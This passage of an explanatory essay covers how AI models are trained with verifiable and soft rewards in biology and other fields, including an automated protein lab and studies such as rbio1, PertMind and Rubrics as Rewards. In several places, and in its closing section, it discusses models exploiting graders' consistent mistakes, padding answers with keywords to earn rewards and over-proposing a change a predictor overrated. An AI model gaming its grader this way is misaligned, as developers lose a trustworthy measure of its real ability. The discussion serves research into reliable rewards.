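Automation helps with some of this work, mostly simple procedures. According to James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, laboratories can so far automate mostly some chemistry experiments, and work with animals is much harder to automate (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

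### OpenAI and Ginkgo's automated laboratory

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published one of the largest experiments in which a language model directed laboratory work. GPT-5 looked for cheaper ways to make proteins by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria, instead of living cells. When DNA is added along with salts, sugars and other chemicals, the lysate makes the protein that the DNA encodes.

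This task suits automatic checking unusually well. The goal was a lower cost per gram, and the test protein, sfGFP, glows green, so an instrument can measure the amount from its brightness. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe each round in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells, with 78 mixtures per plate and four wells per mixture. A program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots then prepared the mixtures, usually left them for 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 received the results as files and designed the next round.

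| Round | Plates designed by GPT-5 | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 began with no example mixtures or results |
| 2 | 32 | Results from the first round |
| 3 | 64 | Some of the extra ingredients GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Better DNA and lysate, internet access, analysis software, more detailed data and the paper describing the previous record |
| 5 | 62 | No major change |
| 6 | 128 | A rubric for choosing among GPT-5's designs |

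In all, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates in six months and produced almost 150,000 data points. The cost of the protein fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698.

That is very fast for biology but very slow compared with formal mathematics. At the speed Xin and colleagues measured, one eight-processor machine could check 36,000 competition proofs in under five hours, and 150,000 in about 20 hours, the time a single reaction takes. AlphaProof had about 80 million formal statements to practise on.

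For cell-free reactions, waiting is probably a bigger obstacle than the price of ingredients. The cheapest mixture costs about $1,280 per litre, so a reaction of 20 millionths of a litre uses about 3 cents' worth. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts. Testing that many mixtures in four wells each would take roughly $540,000 of ingredients, not counting plates and robots. At $1,000 each, 5.3 million mouse experiments would cost $5.3 billion.

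### What GPT-5 contributed

GPT-5 chose experiments but did not learn from them as DeepSeek's models learned from their attempts. Smith and colleagues describe no change to its parameters. The results improved the mixture, but GPT-5 could use them only because it received them in files. Smith and colleagues say that the laboratory produced enough data to support reinforcement learning. That may be true for a short run, but the 36,000 mixtures all concern one narrow problem and amount to less than 1% of the attempts DeepSeek-R1-Zero made.

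It is also unclear how much of the 40% saving came from GPT-5's choices. The results improved sharply in the fourth round, when the team changed several things at once. Michael Jewett, who led the team behind the previous record, said the new recipe is "broadly similar" to his own (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*). But before GPT-5 saw Jewett's paper, it had suggested one of the main savings in his recipe, replacing an expensive group of ingredients with a cheaper one.

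The same difficulty applies to the costs. The chemicals that GPT-5 could vary account for only $34 of the $276 saved per gram of protein. The rest comes from spending less on lysate and DNA per gram. GPT-5's mixtures contributed to that saving if they raised the yield, but the better DNA and lysate probably raised it too. People had also chosen the amounts of lysate and DNA per litre in the standard set-up, which were lower than in Jewett's recipe.

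The project also shows how hard it is to judge an experiment in advance. In the first three rounds, another language model acted as a senior scientist and scored GPT-5's designs. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with high scores and others from designs with low scores. Costs also fell in the fourth and fifth rounds, when nobody scored the designs. A program could check whether the robots could run an experiment, but finding out whether it was worth running took a day in the laboratory.

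In *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI lists several limits. The project used one protein and one cell-free system, the results depend on how much oxygen the mixture gets, and people still had to improve procedures and handle ingredients. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, the mixture produced enough of only six to see with a standard laboratory method.

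### Measurements that vary

Lean gives the same result every time it checks a given proof, but identical biological experiments can give different results. In the first round of the OpenAI and Ginkgo project, the yields of identical mixtures on the same plate sometimes varied by more than 40% of their average. People then changed some of the ingredients so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, which reduced the typical variation to 17%.

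Variation of 17% is still large when the aim is to find small improvements. Suppose one mixture yields 10% more than another, and the laboratory tests each in four wells. If the errors are random and follow a bell curve, the worse mixture will come out ahead about 36% of the time with 40% variation and 20% of the time with 17% variation. Reducing that 20% to 5% would take 16 wells per mixture, so the laboratory could test only a quarter as many mixtures.

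Extra wells do not correct for differences between batches of lysate, because a new batch can raise or lower every result together. Incubation times in the project also varied. Some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours because the laboratory was busy, while others were incubated for only six hours, with shaking. The team put samples with known amounts of protein on every plate, which corrects errors in reading the glow but cannot fully correct for a better or worse lysate.

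The 40% saving is a comparison between laboratories, because Smith and colleagues took the cost and yield of the previous record from the paper by Jewett's team. Laboratories can differ in their ingredients, equipment and habits, so some of the saving may come from the laboratories rather than the recipes.

### From plates to patients

A repeatable measurement can still measure the wrong thing. The robots tested mixtures in shallow wells, but the record was for small tubes, where mixtures get more oxygen and usually make more protein. The team therefore retested some of the best mixtures in tubes by hand. Three of them gave these results:

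| Mixture | Cost per gram in tubes | Yield in tubes (grams per litre) | Yield in 384-well plates (grams per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $422 | 3.04 | 0.29 |
| B | $430 | 3.04 | 0.72 |
| C | $466 | 2.77 | 0.78 |

Mixture A was the cheapest in tubes but made the least protein in the plates. A model trained only on the plate results would have ranked mixture C first. Plate results for B and C varied a lot, so their order is uncertain. Still, the example shows that moving the same chemicals to another container can change which mixture is best.

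The gap between a mouse and a patient is much wider. Drugs normally reach patients only after promising results in cells or animals, yet Mahajan puts the failure rate of cancer drugs at 95%. If those earlier tests are treated as the verifier, only about one in 20 of the drugs that pass succeeds. The earlier tests don't account for every failure, since a drug can also fail because a trial included the wrong patients. Mahajan, whose company uses AI to predict which patients will respond, hopes to reduce the failure rate to 70%. Still, a model that learned from mouse experiments would learn to find treatments that work in mice, and those may not work in patients.

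Faster checks often make this problem worse. Some companies are trying to predict the result of an Alzheimer's trial from signs in patients' data after a few months. Such a sign could save years, but only if it works for new drugs as well as old ones, and showing that it does takes long trials. Mahajan says it is not obvious that any of this work has succeeded yet.

### Protein structure prediction

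Biology also has one of AI's biggest scientific successes. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can often predict that shape from the order of the molecules. Measuring one structure used to take months or years of laboratory work, but scientists had been collecting the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. It held well over 100,000 structures when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2.

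Decades of experiments had produced an archive of protein structures that could serve as an answer key. AlphaFold learned directly from those structures rather than through attempts and rewards, as in RL, but the archive likewise provided a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. The essay *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as programming tasks with tests, from problems that belong to a family of problems with known answers. Predicting protein structure is of the second type. A developer can train a model on some proteins with known structures and test it on others left out of the training data. Researchers have organised regular competitions of this kind, using structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published.

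An archive like this works well because once a laboratory has measured a structure, a computer can compare any number of predictions with it using very little computation. Drug design is different because the archive doesn't contain a new molecule's effect on patients. Where past experiments do cover the question, developers can train on the stored results.

Even for proteins, the answers cover only one kind of question. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape, but not whether a given cell will produce it successfully, which Malina calls a major bottleneck in protein design. Finding out takes weeks of laboratory work. The non-profit Align to Innovate is therefore building another answer key, and hopes to measure how well several kinds of microbe produce more than a million proteins. If the project succeeds, answers to this question will be much easier to check, but only after a great many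 experiments.

### More ideas than tests

As models make it easier to come up with ideas, a shortage of experiments should become more noticeable, and there are already signs of this. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues published a survey of 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. According to Hall, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection.

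Checking also uses some of the time that AI saves. Among scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Codreanu told Hall that the burden varies between fields, because a proof can be checked against formal rules, while a predicted protein function needs a test in a living system.

The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and it covered many fields besides biology. A longer list of untested ideas is also not evidence that science is missing discoveries, because AI makes weak hypotheses easy to produce as well as good ones, and scientists often cannot tell them apart without running the experiments.

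## Biology: learning from stored experiments and simulations

New experiments are too slow to supply millions of rewards, but laboratories have kept the results of a great many past ones. A developer can ask a model what an experiment showed and reward the model if its answer matches the record. Where nobody has run the experiment, another model can predict the result, or a program can compare the answer with a database of established facts. All three checks are quick, but the last two are soft verifiers, which only estimate whether an answer is right.

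Istrate, Milletari and colleagues at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and carries out biomedical research, tried all three in *rbio1* (2025).

### A predicted experiment as the reward

The questions in *rbio1* come from PerturbQA, a benchmark based on experiments with four cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories can keep growing. The questions concern knockdowns, in which scientists turn down the activity of one gene. Genes influence one another, so a knockdown can make other genes more or less active. A typical question is whether knocking down the gene AARS in HepG2, one of the cell lines, is likely to change the activity of ATAD2B.

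To train a language model without measurements from one of the four, Istrate and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained a small neural network on the measured results from the other three cell lines.
2. The network predicted how likely each knockdown was to change each gene in the fourth.
3. The language model, Qwen2.5-3B, reasoned about the same questions and answered yes or no, with four attempts at each.
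4. Each answer earned the probability that the network gave it, and GRPO, which compares attempts at the same question, updated the language model.

If the network puts the chance of a change at 0.8, "yes" gets a reward of 0.8 and "no" presumably gets 0.2. GRPO then discards most of this information about confidence. Suppose two attempts answer "yes" and two answer "no". The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If the network had put the chance at 0.51, the rewards would be 0.51 and 0.49, but the advantages would be the same. The network's near-guesses therefore affect training as much as its confident predictions, unless the attempts also differ in the small extra rewards for format and for mentioning the right genes.

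The table compares this method with training on real measurements. F1 combines the share of real changes that a model finds with the share of its predicted changes that are real.

| Source of the reward | F1 | Real changes found | Unchanged genes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real measurements | 0.750 | 82.7% | 93.9% |
| The network's predictions | 0.669 | 80.7% | 90.2% |
| None (the original model) | 0.231 | 52.9% | 51.5% |

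The original model performed close to chance. These scores imply that the right answer is "yes" for only about one question in seven. When the model trained on predictions forecast that a gene would change, it was right about 57% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on measurements.

The comparison favours real measurements because the model trained on them had results from all four cell lines. When Istrate and colleagues trained it on only three and tested it on the fourth, the two methods had similar F1 scores, and the model trained on predictions found more of the real changes. With a fifth of the training data, the scores were also close, at 0.578 for measurements and 0.588 for predictions. A mixture of the two scored 0.648.

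A simulation can replace some measurements, but it still depends on others. The small network learned from real experiments on three cell lines, so it can only pass on what those experiments and the gene descriptions it received imply about the fourth. The language model also learns the network's mistakes, because they are consistent. The main comparisons include two other prediction systems but not the small network, so they do not show whether the language model outperforms it.

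Istrate and colleagues based the database check on the Gene Ontology, which records what scientists know about each gene's function. One version of the reward counted how many of the database's keywords for a gene appeared in the model's reasoning. Another version increased with the probability the model assigned to the database's descriptions. Neither version depends on whether the final answer is right, so a model could earn the reward by stating facts that are irrelevant to the question.

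Training on the Gene Ontology led the model to detect more real changes but also to give more false alarms. This training worked best as a first stage, before training on measurements or predictions. When it came after them, it made the model worse.

### PertMind and 100 million cells

*PertMind* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a larger project, takes its rewards from recorded results. It uses Tahoe-100M, a collection of about 100 million single-cell profiles from experiments in which scientists treated cell lines with drugs. Each profile shows how active the genes were in one cell. A question names a cell line, a drug and a gene, and the model has to answer "up", "down" or "no".

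A program sets the correct label from the recorded statistics. "Up" means the gene became at least 1.5 times as active and chance is an unlikely explanation. "Down" means an equally large fall. "No" means the gene's activity changed by less than about 15%, there was no statistical sign of an effect, and the gene was active enough to measure. If a gene's activity starts at 100, a reliable rise to 160 counts as "up" and a rise to 105 can count as "no". A rise to 125 fits neither label, so the program discards the question.

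These rules produce very many questions without anyone writing them. But they make the task easier than real prediction, because a scientist does not know in advance which cases are borderline. If scientists tested a drug at several doses, the label comes from the dose with the largest effect. "Up" therefore means that the gene's expression rose under at least one set of conditions, which may not include the dose a patient would take.

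PertMind began as Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues had it attempt each question eight times and fine-tuned it on attempts that gave the right label and supported their claims with the information provided. They then applied GRPO with the reward

R = R_gene + 0.15 × m × R_pathway + 0.05 × R_format.

R_gene is 1 for the right label and 0 otherwise. R_format is 1 if the answer has the required form. R_pathway is the share of pathways the model gets right. A pathway is a group of genes that take part in the same process. The model receives up to three pathways that include the gene and must say whether each went up, went down or did not change. A program works out the correct answers from the other genes in each pathway, so that the gene's own result does not count twice. The value of m is 0 if none of the pathways has a clear answer and 1 otherwise.

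An attempt with the right gene label, two of three pathways right and the correct format earns 1 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.15. An attempt with the wrong label earns at most 0.20, so a right label always earns more. However, when all eight attempts have the wrong label, only the small rewards differ, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales those differences up to the usual size. The model can then learn about pathways even from a question where every label was wrong, but training also reinforces whichever wrong label came with the better pathway answers.

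Unlike *rbio1*, PertMind gives uncertain results less influence. After GRPO calculates the advantages, PertMind multiplies the whole update by a weight between 0.1 and 1. A fourfold rise with very strong statistical support gets a weight of 1, while a result that barely qualifies as "up" gets 0.1.

### Which parts of PertMind's training helped

Wu and colleagues kept five cell lines out of training and tested the model on them. PertMind matched or slightly exceeded a system built around Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model from Google. They also tested versions of PertMind without some of its parts:

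| Training | Result on the five new cell lines |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on its own accepted attempts | First substantial gain over the original model |
| The same, then RL with the gene reward | A further, modest gain |
| The same, with pathways described in the prompt but not rewarded | No better than the gene reward alone |
| RL with gene and pathway rewards | Best |
| RL with the gene reward and shuffled pathway labels | Worse than fine-tuning alone |

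The modest gain from the gene reward understates the value of the recorded results, since the model had already been fine-tuned on attempts selected using them. The shuffled labels are a useful control because they kept the form of the reward but made it wrong. They cancelled the benefit of a correct gene reward with nearly seven times the weight. This may be because GRPO enlarges small differences in reward, so the shuffled labels had the main influence on training whenever all eight attempts agreed on the gene.

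The test on new cell lines is easier than it sounds, because the same drugs and genes appear in training and the prompt can include how the same gene responded to the same drug in other cell lines. In many cases the model may only have to judge whether the new cells will respond in the same way. None of the comparison systems simply copies the most common response from the other cell lines, so it is hard to tell how much biology the task requires.

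Wu and colleagues think that training mainly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Their evidence is that the original model often gave the right label at least once when it had up to 50 attempts. But with only three labels, random guessing gives the right one at least once in ten attempts about 98% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of the original model's ability.

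Researchers increasingly reward models for steps towards an answer as well as for the answer itself. *PertReason* (2026) also trains a model to predict the effects of changes to cells, using a reward that combines whether the label is correct with feedback on the mechanism the model proposes.

### Tasks that PertMind had not practised

The best evidence that PertMind learned something general comes from tasks outside its training. One of these reversed the training task. PertMind was given the genes that had changed in human T cells, a type of immune cell, and had to identify which of 69 candidate genes scientists had altered. A random guess would be right about 1.4% of the time. PertMind did much better than both the original model and the version with fine-tuning alone. CellNavi, a system built for this task, was slightly more accurate on average, but its accuracy fell almost to zero for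 some genes, while PertMind's varied less.

A harder test used 131 experiments in which scientists had altered two genes at once, with 105 candidates to rank. CellNavi ranked the easier gene of each pair higher than PertMind did, but PertMind did better on the other gene.

PertMind also helped larger models predict the results of genetic screens, experiments that alter many genes to find those that affect a trait, such as a cell's survival. PertMind wrote a short briefing on the relevant biology from the plan for each screen, and another model used the briefing to rank 100 genes. Across 334 screens, the briefings improved the rankings by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5 for all five types of trait. On a subset of 36 screens, a briefing written for a different screen did not produce the gain and general notes produced a smaller one, so the benefit came from information about the particular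 screen and not just from a longer prompt.

These results are encouraging because reinforcement learning on one narrow kind of question improved performance on several others. But the tasks still involved predicting results that laboratories had already recorded, and PertMind's scores on general knowledge tests fell slightly.

### Questions made from datasets and papers

Bigaud, Cabeli and colleagues (2025), in *OwkinZero*, found much less reliable transfer. They turned experimental data and drug databases into more than 300,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. They then trained Qwen3 models on seven of the sets and left out the eighth, which asks which of two sites on a protein would be a better target for a drug. The results for the model with 8 billion parameters include:

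| Subject of the questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Genes in different parts of a tumour | 71.0% | 99.7% |
| Pathways that a drug affects | 46.1% | 79.7% |
| Genes in tumours and healthy tissue | 45.5% | 61.6% |
| Other features of genes in cancers | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| Protein sites (not in training) | 70.0% | 55.5% |
| Average of all eight sets | 60.3% | 76.8% |

The average score rose by 16.5 points, but the score on the set left out of training fell almost to chance. A larger model lost about six points on that set. Some models trained on a single set improved on other sets, so transfer was possible but hard to predict.

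The near-perfect score in the first row is also suspicious. Biological measurements are noisy, and a model that gets almost every question right may have found a pattern in how the questions were made. Models trained on the mixture also became less consistent. In one example from Bigaud and colleagues, the model found no evidence that blocking one gene would affect another, concluded that the answer was "no", then chose the other option.

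Scientific papers are another source of questions. In *BioAlchemy*, Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026) had language models write 345,000 questions from 77,700 papers. Most are multiple-choice, so a program can check the answers by exact match. Earlier collections relied heavily on textbooks and web pages. Compared with current research, they covered too much botany and zoology and too little computational biology. Hsu and colleagues selected questions to bring the mix of subjects closer to that of recent papers.

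An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 33.7% on five biology tests before training. Reinforcement learning on a sample of about 50,000 questions raised the average to 40.4%, compared with 36.2% when the model imitated another model's written answers. With 150,000 questions, the average reached 42.8%. Accuracy rose from 8.4% to 22.3% on questions about DNA and protein sequences but did not improve on questions about medical research abstracts. More than 40% of the average gain came from a single test that, judging by its scores, has only 19 questions.

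If a paper's conclusion is wrong, a question based on that conclusion will have a wrong reference answer, and exact matching will reward the model for repeating it.

### Analysing the data again

A developer can give a model the original data and check its analysis instead of trusting a paper's conclusion. Kenny Workman, a co-founder of the data company LatchBio, argues in *Verifiable Environments for AI in Biology* (2026) that data analysis could do for biology what running code does for programming, because the experiment is already complete and a computer can carry out every remaining step.

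LatchBio's tasks mostly use spatial data, which show where in a tissue each gene is active. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits real analyses into 146 tasks. Each task gives an AI agent a question and the data as they stood just before one step of the analysis. A program then grades the answer. If the answer is a list of genes, the program can measure how much it overlaps with the expected list. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 38.4% with basic software around it and 61.7% with LatchBio's own software.

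A fair grader is hard to write because several analyses may be defensible. One task asked for the correlation between two kinds of gene activity in neighbouring brain cells. The agent had to decide which genes to include, how to adjust the measurements and how close two cells had to be to count as neighbours. Each choice could change the correlation, so a program that accepted only one number could reject sound work, just as software tests reject a correct function with an unexpected name. After scientists had tried the tasks in two rounds, LatchBio published 115 that an independent expert had solved from the prompt and data.

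Longer tasks also exposed problems with the published science. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to get from nearly raw data to a scientific conclusion. They took candidate conclusions from papers but dropped many because they could not reproduce them reliably from the data. Any method that treats published conclusions as correct answers risks including some that cannot be reliably reproduced.

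The three best combinations of model and software each passed 8 of 72 runs on the 24 tasks. None solved more than five tasks even once in three attempts, so a model would have had nothing to learn from on most tasks. LatchBio had models grade the intermediate steps against rubrics, but the grades agreed only loosely with the final results, and Workman does not yet consider them reliable enough for training. Newer models may do better, but each long task took three people about a week to build.

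OpenAI avoids doubtful answer keys by generating the data itself. *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* explains that because the company controls how the data are generated, it knows the right answer and a program can check it. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the 129 problems, compared with 12.0% for GPT-5.5. Generated data can teach a model to analyse evidence correctly, but they contain only the biology that their designers put in.

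### Biology that nobody has measured

A stored result covers only the cells, genes and drugs in the original experiment. Bigaud and colleagues point out that such experiments usually use a limited set of cell lines and genes, which leaves out much of human biology. A cell line in a dish has no immune system or blood supply, so training on its results cannot show how these would affect the outcome.

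A model could go beyond the stored data if it learned principles that also apply to new cases. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* that this is harder in biology than in mathematics, because a new disease or species may involve a different mechanism, while a new mathematics problem often has the same underlying structure as the practice problems.

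The researchers trained more than 100 models and tested them on pathways, a disease and species absent from the training data. Imitating worked examples soon made the models too specialised. In one case, accuracy on familiar pathways rose from about 68% to 90%, while accuracy on new ones peaked at about 73% and then fell back to 68%. Reinforcement learning after a short period of imitation improved results on unfamiliar biology, by about five percentage points for pathways and up to eight for protein function. These gains suggest that the method can generalise somewhat beyond its data, at least when the new cases resemble the old ones in some way.

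Good simulators are also hard to tell from mediocre ones. Decoding Bio's newsletter *BioByte 163* describes a simple method called Rhaister that matches or beats STATE, a leading model of how cells respond to change. Rhaister predicts the results about as well as one half of the measurements predicts the other half. Above that level, a higher score mostly reflects noise, so the benchmark cannot show which simulator would give better rewards. Rhaister also needs a small standard set of new experiments for each kind of cell. That may be a good compromise, since a few real measurements in the right cells could correct errors a simulator would otherwise pass on.

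### From a recorded result to a treatment

Even a perfect prediction of gene activity would not show that a treatment works. When Wu and colleagues asked about the cancer drug vemurafenib, PertMind correctly linked it to lower activity of MKI67, a gene associated with cell division. Published research already supported the main steps of its explanation. A new treatment would also have to reach the right tissue, work at a safe dose and help patients, which records of gene activity in a dish don't measure.

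The more realistic use is to choose which experiments to run. In the *rbio1* test, about one knockdown question in seven had the answer "yes", but 57% of the changes that the simulation-trained model predicted were real. If that held in new experiments, a laboratory that tested only the predicted changes would find about four times as many real ones per test as by choosing at random. But it would miss about a fifth of the real changes, perhaps including the most surprising ones, because a model trained on past results may be worst at predicting exceptions to them.

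Nobody has shown that the advantage holds in new experiments. The papers on *rbio1*, PertMind, OwkinZero and BioAlchemy all evaluate their models on existing data or written questions, and none reports a new laboratory test of a prediction. Wu and colleagues suggest having PertMind propose experiments and then training it on the results, but they have not done so. OpenAI and Ginkgo tested GPT-5's proposals in an automated laboratory but did not train the model on the results.

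## Grading answers that no program can check

A program could score PertMind because the only possible answers were "up", "down" and "no". Medical advice, legal opinions and explanations in economics are written in sentences, and two good answers may share almost no phrases. To train models on such questions, developers usually have another model judge the answers. This grader, called a soft verifier, needs a standard, such as a reference answer, a rubric or the results of past experiments. Another method uses no grader and rewards the model being trained according to the probability it assigns to a reference answer.

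### Comparing an answer with a reference

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used 638,000 university examination questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. The questions were multiple-choice, so the researchers removed the options and asked for a free-form answer. Experts had written every reference answer, but a simple rule could check answers to only 45.4% of the questions.

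Their grader, a 7-billion-parameter language model, received the question, the reference answer and the last step of the answer being graded, and judged whether that step matched the reference. The reward was roughly the probability the grader gave to a match, so a 70% probability earned about 0.7. The grader was trained on 160,000 verdicts from a 72-billion-parameter model. Comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than marking it unaided. For example, someone who knows little medicine can often tell whether two diagnoses are the same.

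For comparison, they trained other models with a rule that looked for the reference text inside the answer. The table shows accuracy after training on increasing numbers of questions:

| Training questions | School mathematics, rule | School mathematics, grader | University subjects, rule | University subjects, grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 60,000 | 63.1% | 63.6% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
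| 100,000 | 51.7% | 65.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% |

The untrained model scored 15.0% on the university subjects, so by 100,000 questions, training with the rule had lost most of its early benefit. This is probably because the rule makes the same mistakes every time. It rejects correct answers that are worded differently and accepts wrong ones that contain the right phrase, and longer training gives the model more opportunity to learn from these incorrect grades.

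The 72-billion-parameter model used to train the grader also scored the final test, so any bias the two models share would raise the score without improving the answers. The 72-billion-parameter model's judgments agreed closely with GPT-4o's, and Su and colleagues report in the 2026 version of their paper that strong models also agree well with human evaluators when given a reference answer.

### Writing a rubric for each question

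A single reference is less useful when a good answer has to do several things at once. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models turn reference answers in medicine and science into lists of weighted criteria. A grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j,

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a pitfall 0.9.

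One question in their dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Suppose answer A does the calculation and recommends the full 780, while answer B recommends 150, explains why and warns of the risk, but shows no working.

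| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose should be partial | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the steps to 780, then the lower dose | 0.7 | Partly met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Says the condition is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | Partly met | Not met |
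| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | Not met | Met |

The weights add up to 5.3. A strict grader gives no credit for a partly met criterion, so answer A earns 1.7/5.3, or 0.32, and answer B earns 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. A lenient grader that accepts the two partly met criteria gives answer A a score of 0.51. Training would then favour answer A, which recommends five times the reference dose.

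Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one mark out of ten, which worked better overall than adding up the weights. They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors:

| What the grader had besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
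| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

Models could evidently write rubrics about as useful as the doctors' when given a good reference answer. Rubrics written without one also helped, which matters for tasks such as creative writing, where no reference answer exists. However, GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and the main HealthBench evaluation, so some of the improvement may come from learning to satisfy that model. Accuracy also rose on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, where this is much less of a concern. The best rubric method scored up to 7% higher there, in relative terms, than training on marks that a grader gave without a rubric.

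*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) compares a soft verifier with an exact one on a task where both can be used. A model was trained to follow instructions that a program can check, such as using exactly three bullet points, but the reward came from a model that graded each item on a model-written checklist. The trained model's score on the IFEval benchmark rose from 73.9% to 85.0%, compared with 88.9% when the program supplied the reward, so the soft verifier produced about three-quarters of the gain from the exact one.

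Most of the shortfall came from the checklists. In shorter runs, the model reached 84.0% with model-written checklists, 86.6% with the true list of requirements and the same grader, and 87.2% with the program.

Splitting the task into separate requirements also made the grader more accurate. When it judged a whole answer at once, one grader recognised 47.7% of correct answers and 66.2% of faulty ones. When it judged one requirement at a time, the figures were 87.3% and 71.7%. This raised J, the gap between the pass rates of right and wrong attempts, from 0.14 to 0.59. However, an answer that meets two of three requirements still earns 2/3 of the reward, even if the third was the one that mattered.

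### Using the model's own probability

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, do without a grader. The model reasons about a question, and a program then inserts the reference answer and calculates how probable the model found it at that point. For a question x, reasoning z and reference answer y*, the reward is

R = π(y* | x, z).

Suppose that after some reasoning the model has a 30% chance of writing the right answer. A perfect checker would score 30% of its attempts as 1 and the rest as 0, for an average of 0.3. If only one wording counts as right, rewarding the reasoning with 0.3 directly gives the same average. Training is also steadier, because the reward no longer depends on which answer the model happens to write.

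The researchers trained models on about 61,000 questions from many fields and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering subjects from law to physics. Their method raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with a grader, a separate model that compared answers with the references, raised it to 65.9%. In law, the score rose from 31.4% to 37.3% with their method and to 35.4% with the grader. The two methods tied in biology, and with a smaller model they were almost equal overall. The main advantage of their method is that developers do not have to run a grader, and the model in training cannot exploit one.

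This method works best for short answers, and Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with answers of fewer than seven tokens. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is about 0.5%. *RLPR* (2025) instead uses the average probability per token, which here is 0.9. A correct answer in different words can still score badly. Even a number can be written as "1.6" or "8/5", and a legal argument can be worded acceptably in far more ways.

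### Predicting the results of AI experiments

For some questions, checking an answer requires an experiment, and running one for every answer would cost too much. Biologists trained *rbio1* on predicted results instead, and Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to AI research in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They wanted a model to propose better designs and training recipes for small language models. Testing one proposal could take about 45 hours on a powerful processor, and the roughly 25,600 tests needed for a typical reinforcement learning run would cost more than $16 million.

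The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to predict how much each proposal would help, based on the records of 100 real experiments. Three times during training, they carried out the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest and added the results to its records. These rounds took another 100 experiments in total.

They then tested the trained model's proposals in real experiments on new tasks. For standard language models, its proposals reduced prediction error by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, while the untrained Qwen model's proposals increased it by an average of 7.9 thousandths. The trained model's proposals still made results worse 39% of the time.

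The added experiments were essential. When the records stayed fixed, GPT-6 Sol at first picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time, but this fell to 37%, worse than chance, by the end of a longer run. GPT-6 Sol had overrated one change to the training procedure, and the model proposed that change more and more often. When GPT-6 Sol regularly received real experimental results, its accuracy stayed above 60%. This cycle of proposals and experiments is much easier to run in AI research than in biology, because an AI experiment takes hours and produces a single number.

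### In what sense these rewards are verifiable

Gunjal and colleagues note that RLVR is a special case of their formula, a rubric with a single criterion such as "the answer matches". This does not make every rubric verifiable. A mathematics reward is reliable because a definite procedure checks the answer against the criterion, whereas a rubric reward depends on a model's judgement.

Soft rewards are verifiable in the weaker sense that someone can state the standard before the model answers, and another person can check any verdict against it. A doctor can see whether answer A warns about overcorrection, and Lin and colleagues can run an experiment to test a prediction. A reward model trained on people's preferences gives a score without any such standard. Even with a stated standard, training produces far too many verdicts for people to check more than a sample.

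### Training that finds the grader's mistakes

The main objection to model graders is that the model being trained may learn to exploit a mistake the grader keeps making, just as it can exploit a weak test suite.

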